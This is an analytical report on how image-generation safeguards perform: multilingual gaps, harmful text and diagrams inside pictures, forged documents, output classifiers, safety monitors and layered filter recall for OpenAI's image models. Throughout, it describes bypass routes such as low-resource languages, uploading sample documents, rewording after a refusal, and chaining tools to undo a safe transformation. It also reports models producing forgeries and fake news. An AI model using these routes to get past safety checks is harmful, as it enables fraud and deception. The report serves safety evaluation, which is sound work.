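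Villa and colleagues recommend translating requests into a few well-covered languages before any safeguard checks them. Software would detect requests that aren't in English and pass them to a language model or a translation service. DALL·E 3's rewriter already translated prompts, but only alongside its other tasks. A separate translation step would let every later check work on text in a language it handles well.

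Translating requests before filtering them would probably help, but translation tends to be worst in the languages where it is most needed. A translator may also soften a harmful prompt, which would give the filter a misleadingly mild text. The language model that Kim and colleagues used to convert prompts into dialects refused some of the harmful ones, and another model might soften them instead. Software that looks for non-English requests would also leave dialects of English untranslated.

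Some harmful meanings are lost in literal translation. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined how text models represent harmful prompts internally. In languages with little data, both literal translations and prompts using local expressions were only weakly connected to the patterns that safety training had produced for English. The evidence is correlational and comes from text models, but it suggests that tests built from translated English prompts, like the DALL·E 3 study, miss harms that people express in local terms.

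A picture can also be offensive in one place and unremarkable in another. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to collect about 26,000 examples of harmful pictures, mostly from prompts that looked harmless. Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of a local association between cats and witchcraft. Even a perfect English translation of the prompt would not have helped a filter predict this objection. The collection includes only failures, so it can't show how often they occur.

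Villa and colleagues themselves describe translation as a stopgap. They argue that in the long run, companies need to train models on data that represents more languages.

### Whether better understanding closes the gaps

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five open unified models, which handle language and pictures together, with two versions of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5. They turned off the external safeguards, so the test measured what the models themselves would draw. On 30 detailed unsafe prompts, an average of 61.3% of the pictures from Janus Pro, one of the unified models, were unsafe, compared with 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

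The diffusion models were safer partly because they were worse at drawing what prompts described. A model that understands more of a prompt can draw more of it, including the harmful parts. In a follow-up with 50 complicated prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures 80.0% of the time, and 75.5% of the time when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. None of the unified models exceeded 5.5% in either case.

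When Leng and colleagues translated the detailed prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures because they couldn't interpret the prompts. Janus Pro still drew unsafe pictures 19.7% of the time, about a third of its rate in English. Without safeguards, then, the less familiar language led to fewer harmful images. The extra harm that Villa and colleagues found in Yiddish and Maori therefore probably came from safeguards that worked less well in those languages, rather than from the image model.

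Chinese has plenty of training data, however. No published test appears to show whether a current commercial image system still has the gap that DALL·E 3 had in languages with little data. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers image generation as well as text, and its multilingual tests span 18 languages, but all of them are widely used, such as Hindi, Thai and Turkish. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives results by policy area, but not by language or for negated prompts. OpenAI already has a fixed set of adversarial prompts, so it could translate them, have native speakers check the wording, and publish the results for each language.

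## Harmful text and diagrams inside pictures

A picture can contain almost anything that a chat model can write, such as an insult on a banner, a letter from a bank or a labeled diagram. A chat model may refuse to write something in its reply but still have an image model draw the same words. A text-only filter can't catch the words in the finished picture, because the picture stores them as pixels rather than characters.

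Safeguards that run before the image model can check the wording of text in a picture only if that wording is written beforehand. If a user dictates the text for a banner, it passes through the chat model and any prompt filter, and either can stop it. But when a user asks for a pharmacy receipt, the image model may invent the items, prices and address as it generates the picture. Someone who later reviewed only the text of the conversation would find a short request and an image file.

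*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that people can get current image models to put harmful text into otherwise ordinary pictures, and that safety evaluations largely overlook this.

Tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, suggest that chatbots can be stricter about what they write than about what they draw. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the center repeated its spring tests of six image generators in October, only one company had made real safety improvements. This is only indirect evidence about harmful text inside pictures, because a fake election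 picture doesn't need to contain any text.

### Scientific diagrams, 2023 to 2026

Before the launch of DALL·E 3, red-teamers tried to get it to draw diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported minimal risk, partly because the system refused some requests and partly because building a weapon also requires hard-to-obtain materials and equipment. The pictures also contained errors in chemistry, biology and physics, the three sciences the red-teamers tested.

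Mistakes in generated text and diagrams could limit harm only for a while, because the improvements that let a model draw a correct diagram of a cell for a student also make harmful diagrams more accurate. By March 2025, GPT-4o could render text and instructional diagrams, and OpenAI warned that without safeguards it could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons. The company nevertheless ran no tests under its Preparedness Framework, its process for tracking severe risks, beyond those it had originally done for GPT-4o.

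Its other testing in this area used only 25 human red-teaming examples of illicit instructions. The unsafe rate for these was 0.1%, but one failure in 25 would be 4%. The figure must average repeated runs or partial scores, and the addendum doesn't explain which.

Images 2.0, released in April 2026, could draw dense text, and its thinking mode could research a subject before drawing it. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biotoxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures and judged a few accurate enough to potentially help a novice with a harmful task.

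This finding is serious because OpenAI could no longer rely on the pictures being wrong. It is hard to tell how serious, because OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts it tried, how many pictures the expert flagged, or whether the pictures offered more than a library or search engine. The expert judged accuracy, and a novice might still be unable to follow an accurate infographic.

### The biological safeguards

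OpenAI decided to protect Images 2.0 as if it had high capability in biology, so the safety monitor applies a special biological policy, which OpenAI adapted for images from an existing one. Checking inputs matters because users can upload an existing diagram and ask for changes. The later review of conversations for biological misuse relies partly on reasoning models with strong biological knowledge.

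OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category to test the monitor. It reported that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its similar systems for text, but published no figures. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the policy.

The test was large enough to give a useful number. Suppose all 772 images broke the policy and the monitor caught 90% of them. The 95% margin of error would be:

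1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 772) ≈ 0.021

That is about two percentage points either way. But if every image broke the policy, every flag would be correct and precision would be 100%. Presumably, either some of the 772 were harmless or OpenAI measured precision on other images, but it's unclear from the card which.

"Comparable" is also vague. It could reasonably describe two monitors that catch 95% and 90% of violating images, although the second misses twice as many. OpenAI may have withheld the figure to avoid encouraging attackers, but the same card gives the monitor's recall for its content policies in general.

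### Language-model tests answered in a picture

For Images 2.5, in September 2026, OpenAI instead took existing biology and cybersecurity tests for language models and told the image model to answer each question in a picture. The picture had to contain a scratchpad, where the model wrote out its reasoning, and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, using each test's usual criteria. The scratchpad probably helped, since language models tend to do better on hard questions when they can write out the steps first.

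OpenAI concluded that neither image model in the release, Sunburst or Flare, crossed its "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity, but it kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. It did not publish the scores or name the tests.

The cybersecurity tests were a change from Images 2.0, for which OpenAI had seen no evidence of meaningful cybersecurity risk. It had argued that image models can't create and run code in a way that would let someone scale up attacks. By September it no longer used that argument for cybersecurity. A picture can still contain code that a person copies out and runs.

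Reusing these tests puts the same questions to the image model as to language models. But it probably understates the image model's knowledge, because an answer with garbled lettering may count as wrong. A clear and accurate diagram would also earn no credit unless the final answer was right, whereas the expert in April judged the whole picture. OpenAI doesn't mention repeating the expert review for Images 2.5, so the newer model could fall below the threshold and still produce a few pictures as useful as the ones the expert flagged.

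ChatGPT may also be able to put more information into a picture than its image model could alone. OpenAI describes the tests as tests of the image models, but in ChatGPT a chat model trained on more information can supply facts for the picture. The chat model would have to write those facts into the prompt, where its own training and the prompt filters should offer some protection.

### Forged documents

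Red-teamers found in 2023 that DALL·E 3 had limited ability to produce convincing official documents and that other software was still better at this. The launch version refused one of their test requests, a Missouri birth certificate for a Peter McPepperstein. By 2025, an X user had shown GPT-4o producing realistic bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*.

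Images 2.0 came out on April 21, 2026. Within days, a realistic picture it had generated of an Indian bank cheque spread on social media. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Cheque Sparks Fraud Concerns in India* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, notes that the picture did no actual harm.

For The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), a reporter used the model to make more than 100 fraudulent images with little effort. They included opioid prescriptions, passports, vaccination cards, tax forms and fake alerts from real banks. Many had small mistakes. A pharmacy receipt had the correct total for the items but the wrong state tax, and the map on an Uber receipt showed a car crossing water where there was no bridge. The reporter also doubted that the bar code on a fake boarding pass would scan.

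OpenAI forbids using its tools for fraud. When the reporter asked why the model had made these pictures, a spokesperson said the company wanted to give users as much creative freedom as possible while enforcing its policies. Google's tools also made fake documents, though generally less convincing ones.

ChatGPT refuses some of these requests. In TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence*, it declined to make a fake driving licence "just for fun". The Atlantic's reporter had got one by uploading a sample licence from the Washington, D.C., motor vehicle department and asking for edits. The uploaded picture may explain the different results, as may the wording, the date or chance.

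Identity documents are also harder to forge well than receipts. A café receipt has no official design to compare it with. Identity documents have fixed lettering, set positions for each field and detailed backgrounds, so small errors stand out, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forged identity documents. AI editing leaves fewer traces of cutting and pasting, but it doesn't yet produce flawless cards.

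People are poor at spotting such forgeries. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study in which researchers used GPT-Image-2 to alter details such as totals and dates on more than 3,000 documents. Participants correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing if half the documents they saw were genuine.

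Software that detects AI-generated images has more trouble with documents than with ordinary photos. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 545 photos of documents and 545 ordinary photos, and made AI versions of both with the same open image models. They set six detectors to accept 95% of the real pictures. The best detector recognized 72.7% of the AI versions of ordinary photos but only 59.4% of the AI versions of documents.

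Part of the problem is that many detectors examine only a crop from the middle of the image, which in a document may be blank. The researchers found that areas dense with text gave the detectors more information. Their study used open generators, so the rates may differ for pictures from ChatGPT.

Fraudsters already use image generators. The Atlantic cites an OpenAI report on scammers who posed as lawyers and used an older image model to make a fake bar-association membership card. But one convincing card doesn't show how much fraud depends on AI images, since people have long forged documents with Photoshop.

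A forged news report can exploit a real outlet's credibility in the same way. Notebookcheck reports that CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, asked four chatbots for fake news posts styled as coming from real broadcasters, based on eight false claims. ChatGPT produced almost all of them, Gemini imitated the New York Times and the BBC, and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added a visible AI label. Meta AI refused the false claim. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reports that ChatGPT's new image generator also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders.

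### Can a monitor simply read the picture?

Current multimodal models read printed text well, so a monitor that checks the finished picture should be able to read any text in it. The best public evidence on this comes from *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025), in which five open image models drew offensive words as lettering. Detoxify, a text classifier, flagged all of the words in the prompts. The researchers then tried to catch the words in the pictures, using two filters built for harmful scenes and text-recognition software combined with Detoxify.

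| Image model | Multiheaded Detector (scenes) | Stable Diffusion filter (scenes) | Text recognition plus Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| SD3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

Reading the text worked much better than looking for harmful scenes, but it still missed 9% of the pictures from FLUX, the model that produced the most legible text. A small spelling mistake often caused the software to miss a word that a person could still recognize. Some of the misses for weaker models such as SDXL may have been words too garbled for anyone to read. As image models get better at spelling, harmful text becomes clearer to viewers but also easier for software to detect.

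A modern safety monitor would probably beat this 2025 combination, because it can use the rest of the picture to guess misspelled words and judge what the words mean. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease on a hospital sign but can be a sexual remark about an ethnic group when it appears beside a picture of certain people. Text recognition followed by a text classifier would treat both uses the same.

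OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 are consistent with good detection of hateful content. Of its adversarial prompts about hate, 0.36% led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. Sunburst's highest rate was 2.86%, for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. That category probably includes fraud, though the card doesn't define it. The percentages would fit one failure in 277 prompts and seven in 245, which would mean the difference is based on only eight failures. OpenAI also doesn't report separate results for harmful text and harmful scenes.

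A more direct test would give the same monitor each passage both as plain text and as lettering in a picture. Any drop in recall would come from the change of format. The pictures should include small print, handwriting, several languages and diagrams whose labels are harmless on their own, along with similar pictures that the policy allows. If recall barely fell and false alarms stayed rare, that would be good evidence that reading the pictures is no longer the problem. OpenAI's comparison of its biological monitors comes closest to this test, but OpenAI doesn't report using matched material.

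A monitor must interpret the text in an image as well as read it accurately. It needs enough expertise to recognize dangerous information in a biological diagram, which is a reason to use a reasoning model with a specialized policy. Expertise doesn't help much with receipts, because a fake bill for two coffees and a sandwich contains the same words as a real one, and the user may want it for a film prop or a false expense claim. The chat model might be able to infer the purpose from the conversation, and an employer who receives the bill can check it against a card statement.

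## Checking the finished picture, and what the layers catch together

An output filter checks the picture the image model produced, so it can catch harm that nobody could have predicted from the prompt, such as a sexualized image generated from an innocent request for a picnic scene. How well it works depends on how much of the picture it examines and whether the harm is visible.

### DALL·E 3's classifier and small offensive areas

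DALL·E 3's filter for racy pictures used a CLIP image encoder to turn each picture into an embedding and a small second model to turn the embedding into a safety score. OpenAI left the encoder unchanged and trained only the second model. Because labels based on prompts had proved unreliable, OpenAI relabeled the training pictures with a Microsoft tool that scores how racy an image looks. It didn't trust the tool's yes-or-no labels either, so it checked 1,024 pictures by hand and chose its own cutoff for the score.

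The classifier still missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. An embedding summarizes the whole picture, so a small explicit poster on the wall of an ordinary bedroom may hardly change it. To make artificial training examples, OpenAI collected 100,000 harmless and 100,000 racy pictures, then covered a random 20% of each harmless picture with a racy one. A classifier trained on these alone could have learned to flag anything with a pasted-in patch, so OpenAI also made copies that differed only in having a harmless picture in the same spot.

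The classifier had also checked only a crop from the middle of each picture, which leaves out the ends of a wide or tall one. OpenAI tried checking three crops and keeping the highest score:

s = max(s₁, s₂, s₃)

It measured each change on 64 racy pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The counts below follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Version of the classifier | Caught, out of 64 | Share |
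|---|---|---|
| Original, with labels based mainly on prompts | 1 | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 10.9% |
| Labels corrected with Microsoft's tool | 24 | 37.5% |
| More corrected data | 31 | 48.4% |
| Pasted-in patches | 41 | 64.1% |
| Three crops | 50 | 78.1% |

Checking three crops added nine pictures to the final classifier's total but only one to the original classifier's, because checking more of a picture helps only if the classifier can recognize what is there.

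Most of this progress would not have shown up in a broader test. The patches changed the classifier's AUC by less than a point on three of OpenAI's four general test sets, and the share it caught among pictures from the early trial stayed at 92.5%. The final version still missed 14 of the 64 hard pictures.

The effect on over-refusal is less clear. On a separate test set, the classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless pictures both before and after OpenAI added the extra crops. Taking the highest of three scores can add flags but never remove any, so one would expect at least a small rise. The pictures in that set may have been square, which would make the three crops identical. If so, the test couldn't measure how many harmless wide pictures the new method blocked.

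### Safety monitors and the questions they answer

A classifier of this kind reduces a policy to one number for one type of content. A safety monitor can reason about the policy, so it could allow a swastika in a picture of a museum display and block one on a recruitment poster. A test in *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a monitor may still miss a great deal if its instructions are too general.

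The researchers studied pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as fake records and diagrams of harmful procedures. They ran several detectors on 500 AI-generated pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and on 200 harmless pictures of the same types.

| Detector | Input | Harmful pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% |
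| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and prompt | 43.0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, general policy | Picture | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | Picture | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, separate questions | Picture | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate questions | Picture | 90.8% |

The first six rows are dedicated safety detectors, and the last four use a general-purpose model as the checker. With a general policy, the model simply classified the picture as safe or unsafe. With separate questions, it checked the picture against five harmful uses, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each use, it checked whether the picture had the relevant content, whether that content was substantially harmful, and whether the visual form supported the harm. It flagged a picture if all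 three held for at least one use and no harmless context excused it.

The small open model Qwen3-VL caught more with these questions than GPT-5.4 did with the general policy. The method needed an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one, a modest increase given the improvement. But the researchers based both the pictures and the questions on the same five uses, so the method may do worse on other kinds of harm.

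Most of the detectors, including all four general-purpose setups, flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures. That is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of 200. The comparison didn't include OpenAI's monitor.

### What a picture cannot show

Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful pictures when it received the prompt along with the picture. A prompt can show a purpose that the picture doesn't, but the user may never state that purpose, as with the receipts and the office birthday card.

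Consent also can't be seen in the finished picture. In October 2026, the Guardian tested whether chatbots would remove a woman's hijab from a picture, after a French politician posted an altered photo of a real Muslim woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first declined, saying it couldn't alter a real person's appearance without consent, but produced the picture after a reworded request.

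An output filter that checked only the finished picture would find an ordinary image of a woman with uncovered hair. A filter that compared it with the upload could detect the change, but not whether she had agreed to it. The Guardian's test picture was AI-generated, so no real woman's consent was at stake, but the filter would have had the same problem with a real photo.

A picture also can't show whether the event in it happened. A realistic scene of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box could be a still from a television drama or part of a false news report.

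### Images 2.0, layer by layer

OpenAI's adversarial test of Images 2.0 also shows how much the output filter adds to the prompt filter. An automated grader judged each image ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI then recorded whether each layer would have caught each violating image. Subtracting the overlaps in OpenAI's table gives these counts.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
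| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the image layer caught 598 of the 685 violating images (87.3%). The prompt layer caught 60 of the remaining 87, so only 27 would have reached a user. The prompt layer alone would have missed 156. In thinking mode, 58 violating images got past both layers, compared with 107 with the image layer alone and 242 with the prompt layer alone. The image layer caught more in both modes, but adding the prompt layer still reduced misses substantially.

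Combined recall was 96.1% in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. That looks like a serious decline, since the filters missed one violating image in 25 in standard mode and one in eight in thinking mode. But recall doesn't count the violating images that the model never made. The share of all images that were both violating and uncaught is:

uncaught share = violating share × (1 − recall)

For standard mode this is 0.220 × 0.039 ≈ 0.009, and for thinking mode it is 0.067 × 0.125 ≈ 0.008. The exact figures are 0.87% and 0.84%, so someone sending these prompts would have received a violating image about equally often in either mode.

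These figures cover deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't measure how often ordinary users receive violating images. The test also doesn't measure over-refusal. In standard mode, 2,427 of the images did not violate the policy, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the filters would have blocked. It counts any such mistaken blocks as successes in its headline figure of 99.1% "safe output".

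### Safe transformation in thinking mode

With safe transformation, a request for a gory battlefield photo might produce a picture of exhausted soldiers beside a field hospital. The user gets something related to the request, and the output filter has nothing to block.

Transforming requests, like refusing them, can lower the filters' recall without making anyone less safe. Suppose 100 requests would produce violating images, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle, and the filters miss one obvious image and four subtle ones, so recall is 95%. If the chat model learns to transform 75 of the obvious requests, only 25 violating images remain. The filters might still miss the four subtle ones but catch the rest. Recall would then fall to 84%, even though four violating images reached users instead of five.

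OpenAI's results resemble this example. Scaled to the same number of images, thinking mode would have made about 208 violating images to standard mode's 685, but about 26 would still have got through, compared with 27 in standard mode. Safe transformation therefore seems to have removed mainly images that the filters would have caught anyway. Thinking mode may also have made some new violating images that were harder to detect, perhaps because it researches and plans a picture first. We can't separate the two effects using OpenAI's totals.

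Safe transformation is useful even if it adds little to the filters' protection. People with borderline requests get a picture instead of an error, and if the filters fail, the model will have made about 70% fewer violating images.

Transforming a picture isn't always enough, though, because another tool may undo the change. Ahmed describes an election test in which the image generator Runway drew someone tampering with mail but replaced the requested ballots with ordinary letters. When the testers uploaded the result to Gemini and asked for the ballots, Gemini restored them. Each company's filter had checked a different step. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be better, although a user can take a refused request to another company too.

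Early in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, ChatGPT occasionally made realistic pictures of election fraud, but by October it consistently drew cartoons instead. The cartoons are probably harder to misuse, because few people would mistake one for evidence, and turning one into a convincing photo requires redrawing the whole scene.

The same tests found a gap between ChatGPT's modes that OpenAI's totals don't show, because two modes can fail at the same overall rate but on different requests. The slower version declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo, offered to mark it as fictional, and then refused to remove the mark. The fast version removed it on request. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused altogether.

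### Whether the layers miss the same images

Two filters work best together when they make different mistakes. If the layers' misses were unrelated, the number of images that both missed would depend only on how many each missed. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violating images and the prompt layer missed 156. In thinking mode, the figures were 107 and 242 out of 464. The expected numbers of joint misses are:

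Standard mode: 685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 19.8

Thinking mode: 464 × (107/464) × (242/464) ≈ 55.8

In standard mode, the layers missed 27 images together, about seven more than the number predicted if their mistakes were unrelated, or a third more. In thinking mode, they missed 58 together, almost exactly the number predicted.

In standard mode, the image layer missed 11.3% of the images from prompts that the prompt layer had caught, and 17.3% of the rest. An image that got past the prompt layer was therefore somewhat more likely to get past the image layer too. In thinking mode, the two rates were nearly the same, at 22.1% and 24.0%.

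The gap of seven images in standard mode is weak evidence that the layers share a blind spot. If their mistakes were unrelated, the count would typically vary by about 3.7 images in either direction, and a gap of seven or more would occur by chance in roughly one test out of 15 or 20. Thinking mode's gap of two images could easily be due to chance.

The thinking-mode numbers are also less informative than they seem. OpenAI reran the same 3,112 prompts because the first run produced too few violating images to measure recall, so one awkward prompt may account for several of the 58 misses. The difference in recall between the modes is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a small correlation between the layers' mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

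Even a real connection between the layers' misses might only reflect a mix of easy and hard categories. Suppose 500 violating images are sexual and each layer misses 5% of them, while another 500 are forged documents and each layer misses 30%. Suppose also that the layers' mistakes are unrelated within each category. On average, both layers would miss 1.25 sexual images and 45 documents, or about 46 images in all. But each layer's overall miss rate is 17.5%, and multiplying the overall rates predicts only about 31. OpenAI would need to publish these counts by category for readers to tell whether the layers tend to miss the same images within a category or are both just weaker on the same category.

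The checks on inputs and finished images should share some mistakes, because the same safety monitor does both. If it gets part of the policy wrong, it will probably do so in both checks. But it sees different material in each. A visual synonym can hide the harm in the prompt but not in the picture, and a small offensive detail may be plain in the prompt but hard to find in the picture. This difference may explain why the results are as close to independent as they are.

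How much a third check would help depends on whether it misses the same images as the first two. Suppose it misses 13% of violating images, about the same as the image layer. If its mistakes are unrelated to the others', it would reduce the 27 misses in standard mode to three or four, but if it tends to miss the same images, most of the 27 would remain. A model from another company, or a reviewer with access to the conversation, might help more than another copy of the same monitor.

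The calculation can't detect blind spots that the filters share with the grader. If they all miss the same coded insult, the image never counts as violating and the recall figure stays the same. Ten judgments by one grader reduce random mistakes but not consistent ones. Human reviewers could check a sample of the images the grader passed.

### Images 2.5

OpenAI tested both Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and the earlier Images 2.0 on the same fixed set of adversarial prompts. It sorted the outcomes into safe images, unsafe generations that the safeguards blocked, and unsafe images that the safeguards would have let through.

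| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's rate of unsafe images was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems given the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which one system failed and the other didn't. If the systems were equally safe, the number of prompts on which only Images 2.0 failed should be about the same as the number on which only Sunburst failed.

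When there are few failures, even a large improvement may not be statistically significant. The results for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, of which Images 2.0 failed four and Sunburst failed one. If Sunburst fixed three failures and added none, the p-value would be 2 × (½)³ = 0.25, above the usual limit of 0.05. For a significant result, it would have had to fix at least six failures and add none. The test therefore doesn't establish either that the newer models are safer or that they are equally safe.

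There is better evidence that both new models produce safe images more often in the first place, with significant differences overall and for hate. OpenAI made about 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three would be significant by chance if nothing had changed. Twelve were significant, although many of these overlap, because a model that produces safe images more often usually has fewer of them blocked.

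The rates from this card and the previous one shouldn't be compared directly. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% and 0.84% in the April test and 1.64% in this one. OpenAI may have used harder prompts, changed the grader or counted differently, but its cards don't explain the difference.

The results by category show where the system depends on its filters. The last column is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and shown shares, a rough estimate of recall.

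| Sunburst | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

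Only about a tenth of the sexual prompts led to a safe image, so the system relied almost entirely on blocking. If the filters failed, the rest could produce unsafe images. Companies have had years of practice at detecting nudity, and the filters' record here is excellent.

Most wrongdoing prompts led to a safe image, but the safeguards missed about a fifth of the unsafe ones, a far larger share than in any other category in the table. This may be because forged papers and instructions often look like ordinary documents. The estimate is based on perhaps seven failures, so the true recall could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. "Blocked" may also include some prompts that would have led to a harmless image, in which case all these recall estimates are too high.

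### Outside tests of whole systems

Outside evaluations report much higher failure rates than OpenAI does, partly because they count different things as failures. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that in 80% of cases, OpenAI's new image generator made images spreading false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections. OpenAI's rate for unsafe political images from Sunburst was 0.35%.

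Both figures could be right. OpenAI's grader rated 90.4% of Sunburst's images from adversarial political prompts as safe under OpenAI's policy, which permits many pictures of politicians. NewsGuard counted how often the generator illustrated a false claim. A realistic picture of a candidate at an event that never took place could fail NewsGuard's test and still be safe under OpenAI's policy. A more accurate filter would not close that gap unless OpenAI also changed its rules.

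Google's generator did no better in an earlier test. In December 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson reported in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that Nano Banana Pro had produced images for all 30 false claims they tried, about politicians, public health and well-known brands. Given that result, the true rate for similar claims is very likely above 88%. The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. It found that restrictions varied, so the same request could succeed or fail depending on the company.

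Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of harm. They gave 11 image generators 669 requests for pictures such as false evidence and unsafe medical advice. The generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but 94.6% of its assessed images scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they showed the requested harm. It also had the highest average score for following the prompt.

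Those results are hard to reconcile with a leak rate of 1% or 2% unless OpenAI's policy or grader treats many of the same images as acceptable. Three AI models scored the images, and their ratings closely matched human ratings on a sample of 300. But the human raters used the same definition of harm, so their agreement doesn't show which definition is better. The researchers also measured how useful an image looked for causing harm and did not test whether anyone could use it that way. A child-friendly poster with dangerous advice about medicine is worrying on either measure, but a fake certificate might fail as soon as someone checks its number.

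Across the 11 generators, those that followed prompts more accurately also scored higher for harm, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Leng and colleagues found a similar tendency when they compared unified models with diffusion models.

The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relays a BBC report that a British security startup found ways to make ChatGPT produce sexualized and graphically violent images. Such a report shows that failures are possible but gives no failure rate to compare with OpenAI's.

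### Tests that isolate the filters

Outsiders usually see only whether a picture comes back, so they can't tell which layer acted. Editing tests can show more. If someone uploads a violent picture and asks only for better contrast, the wording is harmless, but the result is almost as violent as the original. If the system returns the edited picture, neither the check on uploads nor the check on the finished image blocked it.

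*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* tested image generators on 5,940 pairs of pictures and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of the openly harmful instructions, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini blocked 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe and the instruction neutral, Gemini blocked only 24.2% and OpenAI's model only 22.4%. When the instruction was harmful, the safety of the picture made almost no difference. OpenAI's model, for example, refused 81.5% of these requests with safe pictures and 81.7% with unsafe ones.

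The exception was sexual content, where OpenAI's system allowed edits to 60.4% of the safe pictures and 14.8% of the unsafe ones across all the instructions. For hate, it was no stricter with unsafe pictures, allowing edits to 65.9% of the safe ones and 68.1% of the unsafe ones. Blocking also worked best on sexual content in the Images 2.5 results.

The low figures for neutral edits don't all represent mistakes. The study took its labels from an existing collection of unsafe pictures, and some of those pictures, such as political images, may be within a company's rules. Improving the brightness of an existing picture may also do little new harm. But the systems refused about a fifth of requests to blur or hide harmful details in unsafe pictures, which is hard to justify under any policy. Both models were smaller or older than the ones the companies offered by late 2026, and OpenAI has since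 begun to analyze uploads and instructions together.

Alibaba's Qwen allowed a more direct comparison, because the researchers could run the open image model on their own computers and also use a version that Alibaba hosts. The model alone blocked nothing, so all the blocking came from the hosted service. The hosted version blocked 1.7% of requests involving safe pictures and 11.8% of those involving unsafe ones. For unsafe sexual pictures, the rate was 61.9%. Sexual content, one of 11 equally large categories, made up a little under half of what it blocked.

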